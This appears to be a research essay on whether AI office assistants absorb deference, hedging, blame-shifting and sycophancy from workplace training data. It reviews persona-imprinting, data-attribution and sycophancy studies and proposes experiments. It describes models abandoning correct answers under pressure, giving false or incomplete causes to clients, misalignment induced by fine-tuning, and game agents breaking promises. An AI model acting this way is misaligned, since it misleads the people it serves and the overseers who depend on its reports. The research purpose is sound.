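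To find out which characters the assistant copies, the researchers gave rival characters different harmless quirks. When told not to do something, a helpful character might start talking about bees and a dismissive one about crows. The researchers also swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn. They later compared advisers who differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts.

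| Rival characters | Assistant shows the first character's quirk | Assistant shows the second character's quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and dismissive | about 50% | about 10% |
| Person giving help and person seeking it | about 30% | about 20% |
| Linked to an elite university and to a less prestigious one | 49.6% | 21.7% |

*Story Imprinting* uses the term "affinity effect" for the assistant's tendency to borrow more from characters who resemble it. The results may conflict with the account of Marks and colleagues. On that account, a story about a man called Alex should be evidence about Alex rather than about the assistant, yet the assistant took on the habits of characters it had only written about.

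### Junior, manager or help desk?

An AI office assistant takes requests, reports to whoever set the task and answers for its mistakes, much as a junior employee does. If it picks up most of its habits from the people it resembles, it may hedge and defer to managers as subordinates do. This is an inference, and there appears to be no public test of it on office text.

Vetter and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 that tracks polite markers of uncertainty. Strengthening it in a model misaligned by bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. In that model, polite hedging seems to be associated with the well-behaved assistant, so the assistant might come to resemble a junior employee writing a cautious email more than a manager giving a curt order.

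Other results count against the hypothesis. Changing who asked for help and who gave it affected the assistant much less than changing whether a character was helpful or dismissive. The effect of universities suggests that prestige matters too, and in an office, directors and senior specialists have it more often than trainees. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) compares traits with a direction that represents the user's side of a conversation. "Accommodating" and "cooperative" lie on the assistant's side, but "deferential" lies on the user's. The similarities are weak, so this is only slight evidence against the idea that models associate deference with the assistant's role.

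Help-desk staff may be a closer match than juniors in general. They answer requests from people they hardly know, usually politely, and they know more about the problem than the person asking. They would be well represented in the Spirit Airlines archive, which includes the company's IT tickets. An assistant that learned from them might escalate readily, because passing hard cases to a specialist is normal in support work. It might also learn to mark problems as solved too soon, if the staff did that to meet targets.

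The assistant could also come to resemble a bot. Marks and colleagues cite research showing that features for chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active while a model talks to a user. Many firms have bots that post messages in chat such as "Build failed at 07:55", without a hedge or an excuse. An assistant that drew on these bots might be more candid about failures than one that drew on the staff.

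Even if juniors turned out to have the most influence, the assistant would not necessarily be evasive with everyone. The engineer in the outage thread confesses to her manager but misleads the client. An assistant that resembled her could be honest with its boss and dishonest with everyone else. A test that checked only whether it admitted mistakes to its user would miss the dishonesty toward others.

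### The rival prediction

A model can learn how bards and ghosts talk without the assistant talking that way. The rival prediction is that the same would be true of office habits if the assistant persona were strongly trained. Training on a workplace chat archive would make the model better at predicting what a nervous junior employee writes to a director, but the assistant's own behavior would hardly change.

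Vetter and colleagues provide some support for this. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found that many were about villains and domination. They then had a model write a suitable prompt for each selected page and fine-tuned three models to reply with the cleaned-up pages. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 per cent, in a run where 32 per cent of answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o mini wrote new prompts and replies based on the same pages, the misalignment rate reached 10.4 per cent, with far less incoherence.

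Human writing about bad conduct was therefore not enough to change the assistant. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether the synthetic examples worked because they were questions and answers or because a model had phrased them. Office chat could help separate these explanations, since people wrote it but much of it is already requests and replies. Wu and colleagues found that another person's thoughts had less effect than the model's own replies. This also fits the rival prediction, though the thoughts still had a large effect.

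*Story Imprinting* is the best evidence on the other side, because GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 had already been trained as assistants and still picked up habits from characters. But the researchers tested them right after training on the stories. A lab that used an archive in continued pretraining would normally train the assistant persona afterwards, which might remove much of what the model had picked up.

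The rival prediction also depends on a clear boundary between the assistant and other speakers, but the two don't seem to be fully separate. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message announcing a coin flip, where heads would lead to a task Claude prefers and tails to a harmful one. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, while the pretrained version was usually close to even over many such tests. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a related bias in how models represent the user's words, and traces it to preference training. In both cases the assistant's preferences affect how the model represents someone else. This doesn't show that other speakers influence the assistant, but it makes that easier to believe.

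A job title in the prompt could matter even if the rival prediction is right. In *Story Imprinting*, telling the model to be dismissive brought out the dismissive character's quirk, which the default assistant mostly did not show. An employer who tells an agent "You are a junior analyst reporting to Dana" might bring out habits that the model had learned as facts about junior employees.

Long reinforcement learning could make both predictions less useful. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and they think that much larger amounts of later training could create goals that belong to no persona. They also describe a simpler possibility, that training for user engagement teaches a model to pick whichever persona a given user finds engaging. If training on managers' ratings had the same effect on an office agent, which employee it resembled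 would depend on the manager using it.

### A test with names and roles changed

A developer could compare the predictions by training three copies of a model on the same archive. One copy would get the messages with names and job titles, another with both removed, and a third with both shuffled among the writers. Borrowing the method of *Story Imprinting*, the developer could plant a different harmless quirk in each job group's messages. For example, when asked for a progress report, juniors might mention the weather and managers trains. The developer would then ask each model for progress reports in its ordinary role as an assistant.

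| Version of the archive | If the assistant borrows mainly from subordinates | If the assistant persona keeps other people's habits separate |
|---|---|---|
| Names and roles kept | It mentions the weather much more often than trains | It mentions neither, unless told to play a junior or a manager |
| Names and roles removed | It still favours the weather, but by less, because only the wording shows who is speaking | It may mention both a little, because nothing marks the words as someone else's |
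| Names and roles scrambled | It favours the weather only as far as the wording reveals rank | It mentions neither, and plays juniors and managers less accurately |

The version without names would separate the predictions best. If the assistant picks up habits from subordinates, removing names should shrink the gap between the two quirks, but not close it, because wording also reveals rank, as it did in Enron's email. If names keep the assistant from adopting other speakers' habits, removing them should make both quirks more common.

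The scrambled version is needed because training can change a model for reasons unrelated to who is speaking. *Story Imprinting* reports that GPT-4.1 chose a charity focused on future generations over one focused on people alive today 16.3 per cent of the time before training, and 69.2 per cent after training on stories in which characters argued for both positions and their universities were assigned at random. When the characters from elite universities all favoured future generations, the figure was 71.8 per cent, so without the random version the researchers might have credited the whole rise to prestige. On open-ended questions, the model trained on the random version stayed close to the original.

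The developer should also repeat the test after the usual assistant training, because the rival prediction is about a persona that has had that training. The Spirit Airlines archive would probably be closest to the version that keeps names and roles, because its records stay linked and a model might infer a pseudonymous person's rank from the replies.

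## Which training data make a model sycophantic, and how can one tell?

Suppose an AI office assistant drops a correct answer because a manager disagrees. Its developer might suspect the chat archive bought for training, but the model also learned from web pages, example replies and raters' choices, any of which could have led it to give in. Data attribution means trying to identify the training data that produced a given behaviour. No public study appears to have done this for office messages. The closest work is on sycophancy, which overlaps with deference at work, although the user a model defers to isn't necessarily a boss.

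### Retraining without the data

The most direct method is to train the model again without the suspected data. For a slice S of the training data D and a measured behaviour B,

`effect(S) = B(model trained on D) − B(model trained on D without S)`

If a model trained on all the data abandons 30 per cent of its correct answers under pressure, and one retrained without one slice of it abandons 24 per cent, the slice accounts for 6 percentage points. Training involves chance, so even two runs on identical data differ a little, and a careful study trains each version several times.

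The method can miss causes that duplicate each other. Suppose an office archive and a set of customer service chats each teach a model to give in, and either is enough on its own. Removing only one changes nothing, so the test detects neither. Shapley values avoid this by averaging the effect of adding a slice to every possible combination of the others. Each source would then get credit for 3 of the 6 points. But 20 slices have more than a million combinations, and each needs its own trained model. A newer method, datamodelling, trains models on only a sample of the combinations, then fits a formula that predicts a model's behaviour from the slices in its training data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) says the older retraining methods require too much computation to be practical, even for small models.

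### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of retraining from a single trained model:

`influence(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)`

Here θ is the model's weights, L(z, θ) is the loss on training example z, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a reply that gives in. ∇ is the rate of change with respect to each weight. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the current weights.

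The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last term gives the example's effect on the weights, and the minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. H⁻¹ reduces this effect on weights that the rest of the data tightly constrain. The first term converts the change in weights into a change in behaviour.

If the model has a single weight, the terms are ordinary numbers. Suppose the loss on the example falls by 0.5 per unit increase in the weight, the curvature is 2, and φ rises by 3 per unit. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.5) = 0.75. If the example is one of 1,000, removing it lowers φ by about 0.75 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00075.

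This estimate assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, that the loss is roughly bowl-shaped there, and that removing the example moves the weights only slightly. The first assumption is often false for large language models, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights also has 49 quintillion entries, so nobody computes it exactly.

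*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, by Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), applied an approximation of influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that larger models drew on training text in more abstract ways, but that the measured influence fell to almost nothing when key phrases came in the opposite order. A training sentence that names the engineer before the manager might therefore seem irrelevant to a reply that names the manager first.

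A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on several tasks and found that it performed poorly in most settings. They blamed approximation errors and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. Their most basic objection was that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

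Kowal and colleagues point to another weakness. A user normally asks which data influenced one reply, and the method tends to return examples that share the reply's wording. For a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the standard method returned training text about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When they replaced φ with the strength of a trait inside the model, a variant they call Concept Influence, the top results concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

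*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says that calculating which training data caused an output is intractable at its model's scale. It instead retrieves the training passages most similar to the output, and describes this as a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

### Projection onto a trait direction

A cheaper method scores each training example by how strongly it activates a trait in the model. It requires a trait direction, which is a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2025 and called their directions persona vectors. To find one for sycophancy, a researcher has a model answer the same questions under two instructions, one to flatter the user and one to be frank. A judge model discards the answers that don't follow the instruction. The direction is the difference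 between two averages:

`v = mean activity in flattering answers − mean activity in frank answers`

The researcher can check the direction v by adding it to the model's activations while the model writes, which is called steering. If v tracks sycophancy, the answers should become more flattering.

The simplest score for a training reply y to a prompt x is the projection v̂ · a(x, y). Here a is the model's average activity as it reads the reply, and v̂ is v scaled to a length of one. Chen and colleagues also subtracted the projection of y′, the model's own reply to the same prompt:

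`score = v̂ · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]`

To see why the subtraction matters, suppose a model's activity consists of only two numbers instead of thousands, and the direction for deference is (0.6, 0.8).

| Reply in the training data | Activity | Projection | Model's own reply, activity | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK, will do" | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | (1.8, 0.9) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| "Whatever you think is best" | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.2 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1.0 |

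The first reply is more deferential, but it is very close to what the model already writes, so training on it should change little. The second reply is further from what the model would have written, so training on it should have more effect.

Both scores measure resemblance and leave out most of what an influence function is meant to estimate. Kowal and colleagues show that the subtracted score follows from Concept Influence if one simplifies drastically, by assuming that the loss is equally curved in every direction and that whatever the model learns from one example carries over unchanged to the test prompt.

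The simplification saves a lot of time. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time spent inverting the Hessian. It took 142 seconds with the subtracted score and 57 with the plain projection.

To test whether the scores picked out the right examples, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on four datasets that were half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. They ranked the examples by score, removed the top ones, and trained again. With every scoring method, this lowered the models' ratings for "evil", as given by a judge model. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make a model more evil than training on everything. Concept Influence was the best method overall.

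The projection methods did well when the harmful data resembled the behaviour being tested. They did badly on a set of maths solutions with deliberate errors, presumably because a wrong sum doesn't look malicious. The plain projection sometimes failed entirely on that set. Office messages could cause the same difficulty. In the invented outage thread, the engineer's message about the hosting provider shows no deference, although she wrote it only because her manager told her to.

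### The usual explanation

Most researchers have blamed preference training for sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in commercial assistants from several companies. They also found that people often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply, and that models trained on people's judgements often scored such replies higher. Preference training will make agreement more common if raters reward it.

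According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions even before preference training, which neither increased nor reduced this tendency. Other researchers repeated one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

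The choice of workplace text matters more if models can learn sycophancy from example replies as well as from preference training. If only preference training made models sycophantic, a developer could train on deferential email with little risk, as long as its raters valued candour.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three benchmarks to test SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) from Hugging Face, and OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) from the Allen Institute for AI. All three projects publish a copy of the model after each stage of training.

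SycEval asks a model maths and medical questions, then disputes its answers with objections that range from a flat contradiction to an invented scientific citation. The score is the share of objections that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their views before asking the model to choose between two positions. A model whose choices didn't depend on the user's views would agree with the user about half the time.

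The third benchmark, ELEPHANT, comes closest to measuring face-saving at work. Myra Cheng and colleagues built it in 2025 to measure how far a model protects a user's desired self-image. It includes 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other forum members decided they had. A judge model checks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a doubtful premise. Yang and colleagues averaged four of the benchmark's measures.

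| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
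| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the model's score after SFT was at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

The 92 per cent figure sometimes understates the effect of preference training, because it includes sycophancy the pretrained model already showed. On opinions, Tülu 3's score rose by 19.9 points between pretraining and the end of preference training. SFT added 12.7 of those points and preference training added 7.2, more than a third. On SycEval, all three pretrained models scored higher than their versions after SFT, so they were sycophantic before SFT. SFT can still increase sycophancy, as it did in SmolLM3. An extra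 training stage between pretraining and SFT had cut that model's score to 24.5 per cent, and SFT raised it to 53.4.

The evidence that preference training is not the main source of sycophancy is strongest on ELEPHANT. OLMo 3's sycophancy score on this benchmark rose by 31 points during supervised fine-tuning and by 4 during preference training. Most of the rise came from the model validating feelings and avoiding direct guidance more often. The pretrained models already tended to accept the user's premise.

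People who answered the same requests for advice validated the user's feelings in 19 per cent of replies, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the models after SFT. Assistants may therefore already be more protective of users than ordinary human writing would teach them to be. But these people were advising strangers, and colleagues who have to keep working together may be gentler.

ELEPHANT also tests how a model assigns blame, by having it judge 1,591 disputes twice, once as told by each side. After SFT, Tülu 3 told both parties that they weren't at fault in 97.5 per cent of disputes, and SmolLM3 did so in 71.0 per cent. An office assistant that did this couldn't help find out who broke the order page. Some of this may be a tendency to give the same answer whatever the post says, since the pretrained OLMo 3 absolved both sides 98.6 per cent of the time without really judging the posts.

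The largest late rise in sycophancy was OLMo 3's 11.7-point increase on opinions. It came during a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, not during preference training. Most companies that buy office data want it for reinforcement learning, so they might look for the same effect.

### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that studies disagree partly because they measure different habits. They tested 13 open models with multiple-choice questions and compared how strongly each model favoured its own answer with how far a claim moved it. The lead of the model's answer â over the claimed answer x is

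`gap = log p(â) − log p(x)`

and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, for a gap of 2.08. After reading "A professor said the answer is B", it gives them 0.5 and 0.4, for a gap of 0.22. The push is 1.86, but the model's answer stays the same. A count of changed answers would miss this.

Every pretrained model already gave more weight to some sources than to others, for instance to a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training kept the order of the main comparisons in 196 of 200 cases, though it often widened the gaps. A large part of the effect had nothing to do with authority, since mentioning an answer without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

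The tendency to give in during a conversation developed differently. When a user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its pretrained version did, and the increase had already begun during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Tülu 3, preference training reduced this tendency.

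This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues, whose pretrained models gave in most often on SycEval, but the objections differ. SycEval's objections propose a specific wrong answer, often with an argument or a source. When Yao and colleagues proposed a wrong answer, the pretrained Llama 3.1 (the base of Tülu 3) switched to it about half the time, close to the 59 per cent on SycEval.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, ran a more controlled test by training Google's Gemma 2 themselves. The 2-billion-parameter version changed correct answers when challenged 2 per cent of the time before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 63 per cent after it. Preference training then lowered the rate to 56 per cent. The 9-billion version began at 58 per cent and barely changed, so the results were inconsistent even within one model family.

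Sun and colleagues labelled the user "John" during this training. The models were later about as sycophantic towards people with other names, which suggests that having someone to please matters more than who that person is. But a name doesn't indicate rank, so the same test with "trainee" and "director" could give different results.

The clearest evidence for the usual explanation comes from OLMo 3, whose sycophancy emerged during preference training, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The paper also found that six other training methods that contrast good examples with bad ones produced at least as much sycophancy, and that a teacher model's sycophancy can pass to another model through neutral data. Using internal scores to remove up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly reduced sycophancy,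 although the same approach worked for other behaviours. Searching for sycophantic text can't find the cause if the responsible text isn't sycophantic.

### Which data scored highest

Yang and colleagues also used projection to compare the training data. They built their direction from 450 opinion questions, taking the difference in a model's activity between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. They then scored samples from each stage, setting the average score across all samples to zero.

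| Average projection | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | −0.069 | −0.077 | −0.034 |
| SFT replies | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preferred replies in preference training | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| SFT examples seen per preference pair | 43 | 17 | 7 |

The pretraining row for Tülu 3 comes from similar public text because Meta hasn't released the data behind Llama 3.1. SFT and preference replies scored about equally in SmolLM3, and neither scored consistently higher in the other two models. But the models saw far more SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all from SFT. Yang and colleagues conclude that most exposure to sycophantic text probably happens during SFT.

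The number of examples is a weak part of this argument, because one preference pair may change a model more or less than one SFT reply does. Preference training also pushed in the expected direction. In all three projects, the preferred replies scored on average 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones.

The highest-scoring datasets raise doubts about what the direction measures. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top dataset consists of school maths problems about invented people; in a typical one, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. For SmolLM3, it consists of summaries of messages, including one in which Michael is pleased with a project's progress and agrees to regular meetings. These replies don't flatter anyone, but Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "pleased". A polite office email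 has both, so it might score high even if it were candid.

The direction did influence sycophancy in some tests. On 20 open-ended prompts, steering towards it raised the sycophancy score a judge gave SmolLM3 from 23 to 49.5 out of 100, and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8. OLMo 3's score rose only from 27.2 to 28.0, though steering the other way lowered it to 16.2. For Tülu 3, scores from the pretrained and final models ranked the datasets very differently (correlation 0.18), so its list of top datasets is not very reliable.

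Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and that a high score doesn't prove that a dataset caused anything. They also point out that larger commercial models, which had already been through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data. Human raters may therefore have taught sycophancy to the commercial models, which passed it on in their example replies. If so, the original cause would still be preference training, but that of the commercial models.

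The first check covered about 1,000 pairs of replies written by people on Reddit. Their average scores were between −0.114 and −0.165, well below the SFT data and even below the pretraining text. The replies readers preferred scored slightly higher than the others, by 0.006 to 0.010.

Raw office messages are also human writing, so these results give some reason to expect them to score low, but they don't show that the messages would be harmless. Part of the gap may reflect only the difference between human and model style, as Yang and colleagues say of the Reddit replies. More importantly, the pretrained models had learned almost entirely from the lowest-scoring kind of text, and they still gave in to 59 to 78 per cent of SycEval's objections. The direction tracks agreement with a user's opinions, so it may not detect when an engineer keeps quiet because of her manager's rank.

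### When trait directions form

A model can represent sycophancy long before a developer would add an office archive to its training data. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in 17 copies of OLMo 3 saved during pretraining. Pretrained models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a character, Alex, who either had or lacked the trait, and had the model continue a story about him.

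Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour barely emerged by the end. The directions changed considerably afterwards. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, where 1 would mean identical, but they could still steer the finished assistant. A second model, Apertus, gave broadly similar results.

Of OLMo 3's training stages, preference training most weakened the effect of steering the model towards evil and sycophancy. The model was also found to become more sycophantic at this stage. These findings are compatible because a model can flatter more by default and still be harder to push into extreme flattery.

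An archive used in continued pretraining could therefore change how sycophantic a model is without teaching it what sycophancy is, by changing how readily or in which situations the model uses a direction it already has. Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't study deference to rank, blame-shifting or escalation, so nobody knows whether those have equally stable directions. If they do, a developer could extract them from the pretrained model and use them to predict the archive's effect before training on it.

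### The missing experiment

The most useful experiment would train two models that differ only in whether their training data include workplace messages. Models trained on The Pile can't serve as the model with workplace messages, because Enron emails made up only about 0.14 per cent of their training text.

A developer could take two copies of one open pretrained model and continue training each on 2 billion tokens. For one copy, 200 million of these tokens would come from workplace messages. For the other, the same number would come from a replacement text. Web articles would be a poor replacement, because earlier experiments found that even bland human-sounding replies and unpopular tweets changed a model. Technical forum threads matched to the workplace messages in topic and message length would be better, because they are conversations between people who mostly have no power over each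 other.

A second comparison could isolate the effect of the social habits. A language model would write two versions of the archive. In one, it would keep the facts and decisions but remove the hedges and excuses, so that people of every rank spoke alike. In the other, it would paraphrase the messages without removing anything, so that both versions had the same machine-written style.

Each version needs several training runs. Suppose the rate at which the model defers has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs on the same data, and including the archive raises that rate by 3 points. With five runs of each version, the difference would be about 2.4 times its standard error, which is barely enough to detect. All the models would then go through the same supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and the developer would test them before and after these stages.

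| Habit | Test | Result that supports transfer from the archive | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | The model reads the same wrong claim, with the same reason, from a trainee and from a director | The director's extra push is larger in the office twin | The director's extra push is the same in both twins |
| Hedging | The model answers questions that both twins can answer, with "I don't know" as an option | The office twin chooses "I don't know" more often | The office twin hedges more only when it writes messages |
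| Blame | The model's own change breaks a system, the logs show this, and a client asks for the cause | The office twin gives a false or incomplete cause more often | Both give the true cause equally often, whatever their tone |
| Escalation | The model finds serious and trivial faults while working for a manager who dislikes bad news | The office twin reports fewer of the serious faults | Both report the same faults |

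The office twin could also turn out better, for example by admitting its mistakes more often, perhaps because the archive contained many blameless reviews. That would also be transfer. The escalation test includes trivial faults because otherwise a model that reports everything would look ideal.

Finding no difference between the office and forum twins would count against transfer only if the office twin predicted unseen messages from the archive better than the forum twin did. Otherwise, it wouldn't have learned enough from the archive to be a fair test. The developer should also decide beforehand what size of difference would matter, say 3 points, and run enough copies to rule out a difference that large. If both twins moved away from the original model by the same amount, the likely cause would be human chat in general rather than office chat in particular.

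The developer could use the same models to test the attribution methods. They would score every message for deference, then train one copy without the top-scoring tenth and another without a random tenth. If the first copy were no less deferential than the second, the scores would have failed to identify the responsible messages, as such scores largely did for sycophancy in OLMo 3.

A university group could run a small version with Enron's email and an open model. Finding nothing would be weak evidence about today's archives, because Enron's archive is old and includes no office chat. Google could run the full version with Spirit Airlines' records once it receives them.

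## Do models defer and save face at work today?

The models that researchers have tested in workplace settings came out before a court approved the Spirit Airlines sale, so their behaviour is a rough baseline for models trained without large amounts of purchased office data. Their developers haven't said whether they used smaller purchased archives. Most of the evidence comes from simulated workplaces, and some from an AI agent that ran a small shop in a real office.

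### Warm emails about awkward problems

Nguyen and colleagues built a game called HR Simulator to see how people and models handle the delicate situations that Jackall described. The player works in human resources at a fictional company and writes emails about five problems. In one, a new engineer wants a private office, which the company gives only to managers. In another, two colleagues blame each other for missed deadlines on an advertisement. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays the recipients and decides whether each email achieved its goal.

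The analysis covers more than 600 emails. People passed 23.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 54 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Three weaker models passed about as often as people, at 22 to 28 per cent. Length explains part of the gap. When the models had to write emails as short as people's, Kimi K2 passed 30 per cent of the time and Qwen 3 passed 14 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people in that comparison. GPT-4o judged the emails, so the scores might not match what real colleagues would prefer.

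Another model rated each email for empathy and formality. Almost all the models' emails scored high on both. People's emails varied far more, and one player answered the engineer with "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem". Models that rewrote people's emails moved them towards the same warm, formal style.

The models were saving the recipients' face, but they had been instructed to. Players were told to write a "warm, professional email" in the brief about the private office, and to settle the conflict "without blaming either side directly" in the brief about the advertisement. People read the same briefs and often ignored these instructions. Training to follow instructions and to be polite would explain why the models complied more often, even if they had learned nothing from office email.

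Nguyen and colleagues also compared ten models as judges and found that stronger ones preferred more tact, which here means getting the message across without saying more than is wise. Among 151 emails that two judges had ranked at least 20 places apart, those that stronger judges preferred averaged 4.27 on a seven-point tact scale, against 3.84 for those that weaker judges preferred. The pattern was clear in only three of the five cases. In the private-office case, any mention of the engineer's higher salary got the lowest mark on the scale, and the stronger judges also penalized it.

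Such a model, used as the grader in an RL environment, might reward an agent for leaving things out. Omitting a salary from an email about office space does no harm, but an email about an outage needs to give the cause. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether strong judges also prefer tact when it hides something the reader needs.

### Is the polite manner a copy of office mail?

The same study offers a clue to where the manner comes from. Nguyen and colleagues asked a small instruction-tuned version of Qwen 3 to make emails as cold and informal as possible. It failed unless the prompt included examples of people's blunt emails. They then measured how well the model predicted different emails, using perplexity:

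`perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t))`

Here n is the number of tokens, and the rest is the training loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

| Emails | Perplexity without examples | Perplexity with blunt examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt emails by the model | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| Blunt emails by people | 38.96 | 10.80 |
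| Other emails by people | 16.18 | 14.63 |

The figure of 38.96 suggests that Qwen got its office manner from something other than copying real office mail, most likely from later training. Real office mail includes plenty of curt messages, so if Qwen had copied it, we might expect the model to predict blunt emails fairly well.

This inference is weaker than it looks from the numbers. A model's own writing has low perplexity because the model tends to choose tokens to which it assigns high probability, so 2.45 is a poor baseline for email written by anyone else. Comparing the two kinds of human email, at 38.96 and 16.18, is fairer, and the gap is much smaller. The blunt emails also came from people playing a game, some of them annoyed after repeated failures. A real HR department would be unlikely to write "If you two don't work together, you're both fired." Short texts also tend to have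 high perplexity because the model has little context for the opening words.

The right-hand column is more informative. With a few blunt examples in the prompt, the model predicted people's blunt emails better than their other emails. Some of the improvement may come from shared topics, but the model had evidently learned a good deal about how people write blunt emails. It didn't write that way by default, even though it could predict the style when prompted with examples. This fits the view that an assistant persona can stay separate from the people in the training text.

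Nguyen and colleagues ran this test only on a model that had been trained further after pretraining. Someone could repeat it on the pretrained version, using curt Enron messages of the same length. If the pretrained version predicted them easily and the finished assistant didn't, the later training would have caused the narrow manner. Even then, office mail could have contributed to the politeness, because subordinates' messages to their bosses are often polite too.

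### A manager who can punish

Politeness can go with firm disagreement, so these emails don't show whether a model yields to rank. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave some agents power over others in a game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent that puts in c tokens ends the round with

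`payoff = 20 − c + 1.6 × (everyone's contributions) / 5`

An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes, so it loses 13.6 tokens by contributing all 20, although the group gains if everyone does so. In some versions, one agent is a manager who sees what each worker contributed and can pay one token to take three from a worker.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. Grok contributed something in 16 per cent of its turns when it had no manager and could not send messages, and in all of its turns when it had both a manager and messaging. In a separate experiment, messaging without a manager raised Grok's rate to 95 per cent. Qwen went from 0 to 62 per cent when its agents could send messages, and reached 56 to 76 per cent when they also had a manager. Most of what looks like obedience to a manager may therefore be an effect of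 communication.

The figures are also unstable. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96 per cent of turns in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another, although neither had a manager or communication. Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials of each version and gave no estimates of variance, so small differences mean little.

Even where workers did respond to the manager, the rules gave them a financial reason to. The prompt told each worker to maximise its own earnings. A manager could spend five tokens to take 15 from a worker, more than the 13.6 the worker saved by contributing nothing. A model that can do this sum will contribute, regardless of what it has learned about respecting bosses.

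Other rule changes also affected behaviour. When the manager's job came with a salary, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals for votes, at rates of 1.4 to 7.2 per 100 turns, while GPT-4o still offered none. When punishments became anonymous, GPT-4o's rate of broken promises rose from 0 to 2.4 per cent and Claude's from 0 to 2.0 per cent. Groups made up of copies of a single model re-elected their first manager in all 27 elections. The challengers split the vote and the incumbent needed only the largest share, so these results may not reflect loyalty to whoever is in charge.

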